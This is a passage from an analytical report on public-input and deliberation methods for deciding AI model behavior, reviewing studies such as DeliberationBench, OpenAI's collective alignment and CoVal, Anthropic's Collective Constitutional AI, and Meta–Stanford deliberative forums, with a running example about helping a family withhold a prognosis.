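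When no bloc is that solid, such a rule tends to favor compromises. Suppose two members of a group of five want the assistant to help the family, two want it to refuse, and one wants it to "weigh the family's wishes against the patient's". If the other four rank this vague statement second, it beats each alternative 3–2, although only one person ranks it first. The group then has a statement it can accept, but the rule-writer still doesn't know what the assistant should do. A vote on first choices would eliminate that statement, so whoever picks the voting rule also influences which statement the group adopts.

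The members never talk to one another. The procedure is closer to a Delphi process with an automated report writer than to the discussions Habermas had in mind, and separating the effect of reasons from that of the majority is just as hard. The system also doesn't check facts, so if three members write that patients never want to know, it can turn their mistake into a well-phrased common position.

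Later critics, including Chwalisz and colleagues, object that AI consensus generators let members avoid facing one another and reckoning with other people's experiences. Practitioners told them that presenting an AI summary to a group as "what you said" puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. Chwalisz and colleagues accept AI drafts that a facilitator checks and the group revises together. They also suggest using AI to point out a strong objection that an emerging consensus has ignored. Their argument is about design, and they have no experiment showing how much people lose when AI does the drafting.

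Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, are more optimistic about AI in deliberation, and cite the Habermas Machine as evidence that models can identify areas of agreement. They think such tools support human judgment without replacing it, but warn that language models' training data and summaries often under-represent minority views. Leaving people out of a summary is already a judgment about whose views matter. The risk probably grows with scale. In a group of five, a dissenter will notice that her point is missing, but among 5,000 contributors she may never find out whether anyone else made it.

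### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

People may also consult a chatbot on their own before they vote. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether this changes opinions the same way a deliberative poll does. The study used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls. Half of the polls' topics concerned how chatbots should behave. In the study, 4,088 Americans rated proposals before and after chatting with one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken. A randomly chosen quarter of the participants talked about travel instead of the proposals.

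The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and about 44% of people who discussed the proposals said their views had changed. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. The control group showed no such pattern, so discussing the issue seems to have mattered. The six models had similar effects.

Hewitt and colleagues see this as initial evidence that the models' influence was desirable. They don't claim it proves the models were neutral, and it can't for several reasons.

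A correlation across proposals can hide a constant push toward or against support. Suppose deliberation changes average support for four proposals by −1, −0.5, +0.5 and +1 points, while a chatbot changes it by +0.2, +0.4, +0.8 and +1. The correlation is perfect, yet the chatbot raises support for two proposals that deliberation makes less popular. A chatbot that encouraged people to support every proposal could produce these figures.

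The two influences may also share a bias. Experts choose what goes into a deliberative poll's briefing, and a language model is trained on a lot of writing by similar experts. If both drew on a medical ethics literature that strongly favors telling patients the truth, both would move the grandmother panel toward refusal. Their agreement would be little evidence that the literature was fair to families. The similarity between the six models is no more reassuring, since they were probably trained on much of the same text.

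The same average shift can come from different kinds of persuasion. A person might change her mind because she heard from someone the policy would hurt, or because a fluent assistant's replies flattered her. Changes in the spread of opinion give some reason for concern about the chats. The spread fell by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls but rose by about 0.1 after the chats, although the rise was not significantly larger than in the control group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not narrow after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that people may have heard what they wanted to hear from the models, which is less likely with an opponent in a small group, but their experiment did not test that explanation.

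### The person who writes the questions

An organizer can avoid facilitators, experts and drafters by polling panelists independently, but someone still has to write the questions. For example, before their discussion, the twelve panelists who ranked three options for the assistant preferred helping to refusing as a group, yet refusing had the most first choices. An organizer could therefore get either result without changing any panelist's mind, by deciding whether to list asking the grandmother as an option.

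In a discussion, panelists have some chance to object that the question leaves out an option or that the case summary is slanted, whereas someone filling in a questionnaire can only answer or skip. A simple remedy is to add a box to the questionnaire where people can say what the question misses, and to rewrite the question if several people name the same thing. The same concern applies to public exercises on AI behavior, where the company that will use the answers has often helped set the questions.

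### Tests an organizer can run

The most useful precaution is to assign facilitators at random and record their views in private before the first session, which avoids the doubt about timing in São Tomé. The organizer can then check whether groups moved toward their own facilitator's position. Giving each facilitator at least two groups makes a second test possible, which works even for facilitators who hide their opinions. Suppose that four facilitators each run two panels on the grandmother's case, and the panels finish with these average ratings:

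| Facilitator | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| C | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| D | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Differences between facilitators account for 93% of the variation in these ratings, but some of that would arise by chance. With k facilitators and n panels, the expected share when facilitators have no influence is (k − 1)/(n − 1), which here is 3/7, or 43%. A better test is to compare the real pairing of panels by facilitator with every possible pairing of the eight panels. Only 2 of the 105 pairings match panels as closely as the real one does, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

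Comparing facilitators won't reveal a slanted briefing if every panel reads the same one. To test for slant, the organizer needs to randomly assign panels to at least two briefings, ideally by writers who disagree about the case. If panels reach the same verdict whichever briefing they read, the writers' opinions probably had little effect. If the verdicts differ by briefing, the writers partly shaped them.

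Organizers can test wording in the same way, and more cheaply, in an independent poll, but they will need a large one. If one wording gets 58% support and another 48%, they need nearly 400 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Each panelist can privately rate how fairly a summary or draft states her view. The organizer should report the ratings separately for each side, because an overall average can hide one side's dissatisfaction. If the seven panelists who favor helping all give the draft a 9 and the five opponents all give it a 3, the average is still 6.5.

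An organizer with a single panel of twelve can't run most of these comparisons, but Spada and Vreeland's other suggestions are more practical. The organizer can ask facilitators about their views and their stake in the outcome, pair two who disagree, and warn panelists beforehand that a facilitator may influence them. Research on persuasion suggests that such warnings help people resist influence, though a wary panelist may also dismiss a facilitator who is only trying to get the other side heard.

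## What have public-input exercises on AI behavior shown?

AI companies can recruit far more than twelve panelists, and several have asked the public how their models should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic collected answers from people who did not discuss the questions with each other. Meta and Stanford ran deliberative polls, with control groups that only answered the surveys. In each case, the company decided afterward what to do with the answers.

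### A thousand people ranking answers alone

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public preferences with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people's values differ, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining the ranking. A model wrote three of the answers to reflect different realistic opinions about the best reply, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants did not review the Spec itself.

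OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its models at the time, rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around the limits of acceptable speech, such as political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

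The 80% figure measures how well people agreed with a model's interpretation of the Spec, not how well they agreed with one another. If everyone agreed with the model on 60% of comparisons and people split evenly on the other 40%, average agreement would still be 80%. OpenAI also warns that another model might interpret the Spec differently, and that its ranker had previously trained on data about human preferences. That training could have made the ranker agree with participants more than it would have based on the Spec's text alone.

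OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and checked whether they brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model judged whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher found some preferences that the automated method missed, such as how participants would want an assistant to treat an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

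OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that can't be seen in a single conversation, such as mass political manipulation. They adopted some changes, postponed others, and set some aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

The deliberation in this exercise took place among employees, while participants gave their first thoughts about individual conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that participants never had to weigh principles against each other, for example by considering children's safety when judging a reply containing erotica. It concludes that future methods need to give people more context and "more time for deliberation".

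### Keeping the conflicts or removing them

In January 2026, OpenAI released more of what these participants had written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had also rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt, each describing something an answer might do. They rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After language models filtered out unusable entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

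The data come in two versions. The full version keeps every usable criterion, including ones that contradict each other. The core version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen for their high average ratings. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion requires the model to avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another requires it to explain the practice's Islamic context. The core version omits both but requires the model to mention gender equality, although some participants wanted the answer to stick to economics.

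Averaging tends to remove the criteria that divide people most. Suppose seven members of the grandmother panel rate "help word the messages" at 6 and the other five rate it at −8, for an average of about 0.2. If all twelve rate "show sympathy for the family" at 5, that criterion makes the core version and the disputed one probably doesn't. An assistant that followed the core criteria would be kind to the relatives but would have no guidance on whether to help them with the messages.

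Some tension between criteria remains even in the core version. For a parent who wants to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", the core criteria include both keeping a neutral tone without personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional beliefs would probably not consider that affirmation neutral.

Participants worked separately and never saw the criteria that others added, so only the person who added a criterion rated it. The scoring formula for the full version multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, which is 1 for one rater and 2 for 16. If one participant suggested asking the grandmother how much she wants to know, that suggestion would count half as much as a criterion with the same average rating from 16 people, because nobody else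 had the chance to rate it.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. When one answer scored higher than another, individual raters preferred it a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the whole group's average ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs.

An accuracy of 60% on individuals could mean that the criteria are poor, or that people disagree. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, correctly predicting the majority's choice is still wrong for the other 40%. A more direct measure of disagreement is how often two people who compared the same two answers picked the same winner. Hitzig and colleagues calculate this, but show the result only as a line on a chart. On the grandmother panel, which splits 7–5, 31 of the 66 possible pairs of members (47%) are on the same side. On a panel that split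 11–1, 83% of pairs would be on the same side.

### What reached the Model Spec

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), many changes to the Spec since its first version came from public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI says staff can often reach real consensus, especially once they have written down the tradeoffs precisely enough to make a disagreement concrete. The public participants had no comparable chance to argue over a draft.

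It is unclear whether public input contributed to the major revision of OpenAI's Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the revision as a response to models that take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI said that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the models within them.

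### Voting on other people's statements

In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran an earlier exercise, Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own but can't reply to one another. They contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes, so on average each person voted on only a small share of the statements.

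Unlike the participants in OpenAI's study, people on Polis could vote on ideas that other participants had added. They shared proposals this way, but few reasons for them. Polis also groups people who vote alike. Anthropic wanted principles that both main groups supported, so it left out statements that divided them, such as those on whether the common good should come before individual liberty.

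Anthropic then trained a test model on the public's principles and compared it with one trained on the company's own principles. It found that the two were about equally good at language and mathematics and the public's version showed less social bias. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules it used to train its Claude 3 models. The exercise therefore had a traceable effect on a product, but participants had not been split on that principle.

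The Collective Intelligence Project also surveys people around the world in repeated rounds called Global Dialogues. The sixth round asked more than 1,000 participants about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that AI was already part of people's daily lives but that they were cautious about letting it act independently. The findings informed a deliberative forum that Stanford organized on the same subject.

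### Meta's forum on chatbots

In October 2023, Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy, to hold a deliberative poll on chatbots. This is the poll in which Goyal and colleagues found slightly more opinion mixing among deliberators than among controls. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for each proposal.

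The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 said they were interested in taking part. The organizers invited 3,974 of these to deliberate and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group. Of those invited, 1,545 deliberated, and 1,108 members of the control group answered both surveys.

The deliberators considered 38 proposals over a weekend, in small groups run by an automated moderator. The table gives average ratings, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), for three proposals that divided people. The last column shows the change in the deliberators' average minus the change in the controls' average, with an asterisk if the difference was statistically significant.

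| Proposal and country | Deliberated, before and after | Surveys only, before and after | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use past chats without informing the user** | | | |
| Brazil | 5.08, 4.02 | 5.75, 5.85 | −1.15* |
| Germany | 4.14, 3.23 | 4.43, 3.98 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04, 4.34 | 5.07, 4.85 | −0.49* |
| United States | 5.11, 4.15 | 5.14, 4.77 | −0.60* |
| **Make chatbots as humanlike as possible, if the user is informed** | | | |
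| Brazil | 6.14, 6.54 | 6.00, 6.16 | +0.24 |
| Germany | 5.91, 5.96 | 5.88, 5.63 | +0.30 |
| Spain | 5.38, 6.27 | 5.35, 5.55 | +0.70* |
| United States | 5.56, 5.66 | 5.35, 5.74 | −0.30 |
| **Allow any use, including romance, if users are informed** | | | |
| Brazil | 4.63, 4.70 | 4.92, 5.35 | −0.35 |
| Germany | 3.77, 4.31 | 4.83, 4.76 | +0.60* |
| Spain | 4.11, 4.41 | 4.38, 4.76 | −0.08 |
| United States | 4.40, 4.55 | 4.67, 4.70 | +0.11 |

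Deliberators in all four countries turned against the undisclosed use of past chats, but without the control group, an organizer would have overestimated the effect of deliberation. In Germany, the deliberators' average fell by 0.91 points and the control group's fell by 0.45, so about half of the drop might have occurred without deliberation.

The forum had little or no detectable effect on most proposals. Chang and colleagues compare the two groups on 36 proposals in each of four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. Thirty of the differences were significant, and chance alone would produce about seven. The true number of effects may be smaller, because people who talked in the same small group were not independent of one another.

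### What happened to the splits

Discussion did not usually settle a split. Before the weekend of deliberation, 44% of American participants favored the undisclosed use of past chats and 36% opposed it. Afterward, most opposed it (52%), but 34% still favored it.

On romance, the German deliberators became more evenly divided. The share opposed stayed at about 50%, while the share in favor rose from 26% to 37%. The combined share with no opinion or a middle position fell by nearly the same amount. Many undecided people seem to have taken a side and, on balance, joined the smaller one. The second survey probably gave a truer picture of what people thought, but an organizer who measured success by how much a split shrank would have counted this result as a failure.

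Deliberators also answered a general question about whether chatbots should be humanlike. Over the weekend, support in Spain rose from 38% to 54% and opposition fell from 41% to 33%. In Germany, support fell from 42% to 40% and opposition rose from 37% to 45%. In both countries the smaller side overtook the larger, so conformity to the initial majority can't explain the shift. But the report has no control figures for this question, and the German change was small enough that much of it might have come from asking people the same question twice. A company writing one rule for both countries would also have found them further apart after deliberation.

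Adding a condition to a proposal often changed support more than discussing it did. Before the weekend, 44% of the American deliberators favored using past chats without informing the user, and 67% favored it if the user was informed. Afterward, the figures were 34% and 75%. Discussion widened the difference, but an independent poll that included both versions would have shown which rule was more acceptable.

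Such a condition is harder to find for the grandmother, because the panel disagrees about whether to inform her at all. The forum's closest question to her case was whether a chatbot could help someone with a relationship without the other person knowing that AI was involved. Majorities in all four countries opposed this after deliberating. But participants were thinking mainly of romance and of hiding the AI's role, which is different from a family hiding a diagnosis.

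### Wording still mattered after a weekend of discussion

One proposal in the table would let informed users do anything they like with a chatbot, including having a romantic relationship. Another would let users do anything legal, whether or not they were informed. After the weekend, Brazilian deliberators rated the first proposal 4.7 and the second 6.6, even though anyone who supports the second, broader permission has reason to support the first at least as strongly. The first presumably scored lower because only it mentioned romance.

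The gap between the two ratings shrank among the deliberators in all four countries. It also shrank among the controls, and in Brazil and Spain it shrank more among them than among the deliberators. Thinking about the same questions twice may have been enough to make people more consistent, even without discussion.

The method of counting votes can also change which option wins. Deliberators chose how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot. After the weekend, 39% of the Americans chose once, at registration, 37% chose periodic reminders, 19% wanted a reminder with every reply, and 3% thought none was necessary. Chang and colleagues describe notice at registration as the most supported option. But the people who wanted a reminder with every reply would presumably prefer periodic reminders to a single notice. If so, periodic reminders would win a direct vote between the two by about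 56% to 42%.

### Close to a direct test

Meta's forum comes close to a direct comparison of deliberation with polling. The participants who deliberated and the control group answered the same questions twice, so the controls show how much opinion changed without deliberation. Everyone in both groups had said they were interested in taking part, whereas many of the controls in America in One Room might have turned down an invitation to deliberate.

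However, only 39% of those invited to deliberate did so, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. This may be why the German groups already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum. On romance, the German deliberators started more than a point below the controls and finished less than half a point below them. If they started unusually low partly by chance, their average would probably have risen toward the controls' even without the forum. The forum's apparent effect on German views about romance is therefore doubtful.

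Even a perfectly matched control group could not show that discussion itself changed people's minds, because the controls also missed the briefing, the videos and the experts. In Germany, Spain and the United States, the share of deliberators who could say what a chatbot's "hallucinations" are rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, and the share who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 points. A participant who warmed to humanlike chatbots after using one may have been responding to the chatbot rather than to anything a fellow panelist said.

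Meta could have separated these influences by adding a third group that read the briefing and heard the experts but didn't discuss the issues. The New Haven design would have cost less, since half of the small groups could have discussed privacy first while the other half discussed romance.

Chang and colleagues include participants' comments about why they changed their minds, but leave most of the analysis of those reasons to later reports. The forum is therefore better evidence about the overall effect of a deliberative poll than about whether reasons or conformity changed participants' minds.

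### The sponsor's influence

Meta makes chatbots, so it had a stake in the answers. It chose the four countries, and an advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts. Stanford researchers helped design the forum and wrote the report on it. Every small group used the same materials, so comparing deliberators with controls would not reveal whether those materials favored Meta.

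Deliberators became more opposed to the undisclosed use of their chats, which a company seeking more data would not want. But the share who thought AI had a positive impact also rose, from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. The experts may have given them good reasons for optimism, or the materials may have focused on the benefits.

OpenAI had a similar conflict of interest, since its own staff chose the prompts, analyzed the answers and reviewed the proposed rules. But it published the participants' responses, so outsiders can try other ways of combining them.

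### Later forums and groups of experts

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. About 900 people discussed 19 proposals, mostly about AI agents, while a control group of about 1,000 answered only the surveys. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants again favored transparency and consent. They preferred to choose actively whether an agent remembers their past behavior, rather than have memory on by default or be asked only once. Use of AI rose after this forum too, from nearly 70% to 84% in Turkey.

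In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India deliberated about AI agents in a forum involving six companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and nonprofit groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing for balance, and some also served as experts.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* found that participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical or financial ones. They were more open to risky uses if the user had to approve the final action. They also preferred agents to ask users about their cultural norms rather than guess from location or language. A panel that took the same approach to the grandmother's family would have the assistant ask what they believe about telling patients, instead of assuming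 it from where they live. That would not settle what the assistant should do once they had answered.

Neither account gives ratings from before and after the discussion, so they do not show whether participants arrived with these views. Neither identifies a product rule that a company changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the findings underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already priorities for the company.

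Experts have also talked through rules for AI in groups. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) built *PolicyPad*, a tool that lets experts write a policy for a language model together. While the group edits the draft, each member can separately test how a model following it would respond to different situations. The researchers tried it with eight groups, made up of 22 experts in mental health and law. They reported that it helped the experts collaborate, get quick feedback and come up with new policies.

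This approach could expose a compromise that hides a split. If the grandmother panel agreed that the assistant should "respect the family's wishes while being honest", members could ask it to write the messages and see which part of the rule it put first. But the researchers were evaluating a drafting tool, and their findings provide little evidence about whether experts who disagreed at the start came to agree in private. Experts in mental health and law also can't substitute for the families the policy would affect.

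### More cases or more thought

The exercises differ greatly in how many people judged each question.

| Exercise | Participants | Questions covered | Contact among participants | Who ran it | Who evaluated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective alignment and CoVal | About 1,000 | Nearly 1,000 prompts | None | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 | 1,127 statements | Votes on one another's statements | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Mainly Anthropic |
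| 2023 forum on chatbots | 1,545, plus 1,108 controls | 38 proposals | Small-group discussion | Meta, Stanford and the Behavioral Insights Team | Stanford |
| 2024 forum on generative AI | About 900, plus about 1,000 controls | 19 proposals | Small-group discussion | Meta and Stanford | Stanford |
| 2025 forum on AI agents | 503 | A range of product and policy choices | Small-group discussion | Stanford and six companies | Stanford |

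The published accounts of these exercises focus on methods and results rather than budgets, but participants' time gives a rough idea of the relative cost. OpenAI recruited about one person per prompt, and each person reviewed up to 20 prompts. Meta's 2023 forum had about 41 participants per proposal, each of whom gave a weekend. An organizer with hundreds of hard cases could not realistically put them all through a forum like Meta's.

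OpenAI's exercise covered so many prompts that each had only about 17 participants on average. If 58% of the population wants the assistant to help the grandmother's family, a majority of 17 participants will oppose helping about one time in four. Meta's forum had between 336 and 414 deliberators in each country, so its majority was much less likely to differ from the population's. A cheap poll of many cases is therefore better for finding the topics that divide people than for measuring the split on any one case.

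Neither approach produced rules for the questions that split participants. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. Anthropic dropped the statements that divided its two groups. The Meta forums published the percentage on each side, which is more informative, but a company still had to choose between the sides.

The companies also used their own judgment at different stages. OpenAI asked about specific conversations, so its staff and models had to infer general rules from the rankings afterward. Meta's participants rated general proposals, which needed less interpretation, but the organizers had to write those proposals first. If the twelve panelists judged the grandmother's case in OpenAI's format, someone at the company would decide what rule a 7–5 split supports. In Meta's format, someone would decide before the weekend whether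 to include "ask her how much she wants to know" as a proposal.

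## How can a panel exchange reasons and keep independent verdicts?

An organizer can collect both initial and considered judgments from the same people by polling them individually, letting them exchange reasons, and then holding a private revote. Meta's forums did this with broad proposals, which took a weekend of each participant's time. The IDEA protocol, a method for estimating facts, can complete these steps in about half an hour per question.

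### The IDEA protocol step by step

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The protocol began when the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions, and its developers later tested it in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (2018), Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain how to run it and recommend recruiting 10–20 people with varied backgrounds.

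Suppose the panel on the grandmother's case wants to know how many of 100 patients in her position work out their prognosis even though their families hide it.

1. **Investigate.** Panelists look into the question without talking to one another, though they may consult anyone else. Each privately gives the lowest plausible number, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in that range. One panelist answers 30, 80 and 60, and is 60% sure. To make the ranges comparable, the organizer stretches each one to 80% confidence. Here that means multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of 20 to 87.
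2. **Discuss.** Everyone sees a chart of all the answers under code names. A facilitator picks out contrasting ones and asks what could make the true number that high or that low. The aim is to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to agree. The guide recommends holding back background data until this stage, because people tend to anchor on any figures they see before their first estimate.
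3. **Estimate.** Each panelist privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate.** The organizer averages the second estimates and reports the individual ones alongside the average. Nobody has to negotiate a group answer.

### How well it works on facts

In the guide's example, a group of experts estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey of one coral reef would find per two-minute tow. All but one said 0.5 or fewer, but the other estimate was so high that it raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the survey's result of 0.14. The discussion helped, but the median of the first answers was already no higher than 0.5, so an organizer could have got most of the benefit by ignoring the outlier.

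The example comes from *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), which reports a larger test on the Great Barrier Reef. Participants worked by email in eight groups, and 58 of them completed both rounds. When participants changed a best guess, it typically became more accurate about two thirds of the time, but changes in a group's average made it more accurate only about half the time. Discussion therefore helped individual guesses more than the group averages an organizer would use, although six of the eight groups became slightly more accurate overall.

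In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) found a clearer gain. Five groups of five people predicted whether 25 published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Of their 625 predictions, 254 became more accurate after feedback and discussion, 121 became less accurate and 250 stayed the same.

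Neither study had a comparison group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second chance to think. Both studies also combined seeing others' estimates with discussing them.

### What changes when nobody can score the answers

The guide restricts IDEA to scientific questions and excludes value judgments, but researchers have also used it on questions with no answer key. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* and *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, experts privately scored emerging issues, discussed them without seeking consensus, and scored them again. The organizers kept scores anonymous in both rounds to limit group pressure. These projects show that the procedure can be used on such questions, but not that the second scores were better than the first.

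A moral panel can use the protocol unchanged for the factual parts of a case. For the moral verdict, it should make three changes.

It should report how the second ratings are distributed instead of averaging them, since few members of a split panel hold the average view.

The range needs a new meaning, since a panelist who rates helping at 7 isn't estimating a quantity. The organizer can ask her which changes to the case would lower and raise her rating the most. She might lower it to 2 if the grandmother had asked her doctor for her results, and raise it to 9 if the grandmother had once said she would never want to know. Those conditions are more useful to a rule-writer than the rating itself.

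Hemming and colleagues exclude people who drop out after the first round, and in the reef study including them made the group estimates slightly worse. A moral panel should instead report its result both with and without dropouts, as in a Delphi process, because departures can look like agreement.

### Which disagreements hired raters resolved

Companies that pay people to label data also face splits. For *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues recruited 316 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Some judged whether product reviews were sarcastic. Others were given written definitions and judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place.

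Workers first labeled the items alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two, and the groups discussed the item in two rounds of text chat. Finally, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". A disagreement counted as resolved only if everyone chose the same label.

Groups resolved fewer disagreements when workers attributed them to personal taste, vague definitions or contradictory evidence. If every worker in a group called a case subjective, the odds of resolving it were about a ninth of the odds if none did. But workers gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it. Workers' comments suggest that it helped when someone pointed out an overlooked detail, corrected a false assumption or referred to the definition.

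Groups also agreed less often when members wrote similar amounts than when one member wrote much more than the others. An organizer who evens out participation may therefore get more disagreement.

Sometimes a member dropped out and left two people with opposing views. These pairs reached agreement more often than groups split 2–1. If the size of the majority swayed people, a dissenter should have given way more readily to two opponents than to one. But a group of three also has one more person who can hold out. The researchers also paid a 50-cent bonus when everyone agreed on a label, so workers had some reason to settle.

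Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that discussion can improve accuracy. They compared discussion with having workers reconsider alone or after seeing only how the group had voted, but those two comparison groups had just 24 and 26 people.

Chen and Zhang (2023) propose sorting cases before anyone discusses them. Their system measures separately how ambiguous each case is and how much raters disagree about it. It collects more context for ambiguous cases and sends disputed ones to deliberation, which produces new guidelines. Panelists who want to know whether the grandmother has asked for her results need another sentence in the case description, because none of them could answer that question in discussion.

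Two studies from 2026 show that agreement after contact can easily mislead. In *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints*, students labeled data in 23 groups, and most said their group had reached consensus. But their labels had an average kappa of 0.62. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement. With two equally common labels, 0.62 would mean that two members gave the same label 81% of the time.

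*DeliChess* (2026) describes 12 trainees who labeled remarks from conversations about chess puzzles and then revised their labels after seeing a reference set. Their agreement with the reference rose from 65% to 92%. The paper warns against treating the 92% figure as independent reliability, because it shows how readily the trainees responded to the reference. The same caution applies to any panel that votes after seeing a majority or a model answer.

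Discussion can also lead a group to abandon a correct answer. In the panels of identical AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested, minority members with the right answer gave it up more often than those with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the members who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of varied models. Recording first verdicts at least preserves an answer that the group later abandons.

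### A register of what remains unsettled

*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a way for cities to govern AI systems that score streets or generate pictures of planned public spaces, and it makes the remaining disagreement part of the official result. In one of the underlying projects, 12 residents in three groups rated photographs of streets individually, discussed them, and recorded a joint rating. Discussion led some groups to reinterpret a criterion or notice different details, so the joint ratings were not simply averages of the individual ones.

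The project kept both sets of ratings as separate evidence. But members didn't rate again privately after their group gave its joint rating, so the ratings can't show whether members came to hold the group's view.

Mushkani's proposed register classifies each criterion as suitable for a common benchmark, contested, or impossible to judge from the available evidence. For contested criteria, the city may not hide the differences in a single score. A separate log records each side's position, its evidence, what remained unresolved and why. For the grandmother's case, a combined entry might look like this:

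| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issue | Should the assistant help word messages that hide the prognosis? |
| Positions | Help, because the relatives know her and will live with her distress. Refuse, because deceiving her wrongs her whatever they intend. |
| Evidence | Statements from a deceived patient and from a relative who kept a secret |
| Remaining disagreement | The private revote was 7–5. Members expect similar consequences but disagree about whether the family may decide for her. |
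| Status | Contested, so no single average |
| Next step | The rule-writer tests a version in which the assistant suggests asking her how much she wants to know, and reports back in three months. |

The last field keeps hard questions from being recorded in the register and then ignored. A standing group of residents would update the register and could recommend pausing a system that exceeded its permitted uses. These are proposals, and Mushkani leaves open whether cities would use such powers.

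Mushkani also argues for recording indecision. In another of the projects, residents compared images from an AI model before and after training on local preferences. They preferred the trained model's image in 33% of 2,100 comparisons and the original's in 14%, and were neutral in 52%. Leaving out the neutral answers would have raised the trained model's share to 70%. A moral panel should likewise offer "I can't decide from this description" as an option separate from the midpoint of the scale, and report how many members chose it.

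### A design for 120 people

None of these procedures separates the effects of time, the majority, reasons and talk. An organizer with 120 panelists could separate them for the grandmother's case. Suppose the panelists first split in the same proportion as the original twelve, with 70 for helping and 50 against.

In the first session, panelists work alone. They read the case, rate helping from 0 to 10, and write down their main reason, the best reason they can think of for the other side, and what the question leaves out.

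A week later, the organizer randomly assigns people to four arms, keeping the same balance of opinion in each:

| Arm | People | For and against at first | What they do before voting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest only | 24 | 14–10 | An unrelated task |
| Count only | 24 | 14–10 | Learn that the panel split 70–50 |
| Reasons only | 24 | 14–10 | Read three anonymous reasons on each side, without the count |
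| Discussion | 48 | 28–20 | Read reasons in the same way, then talk in 12 groups of four |

Eight of the discussion groups start split 2–2, and four start split 3–1 for helping. Each reader gets a different random selection of reasons, so readers don't all respond to the same few texts, and the organizer can check whether a particular reason tends to precede a change of mind.

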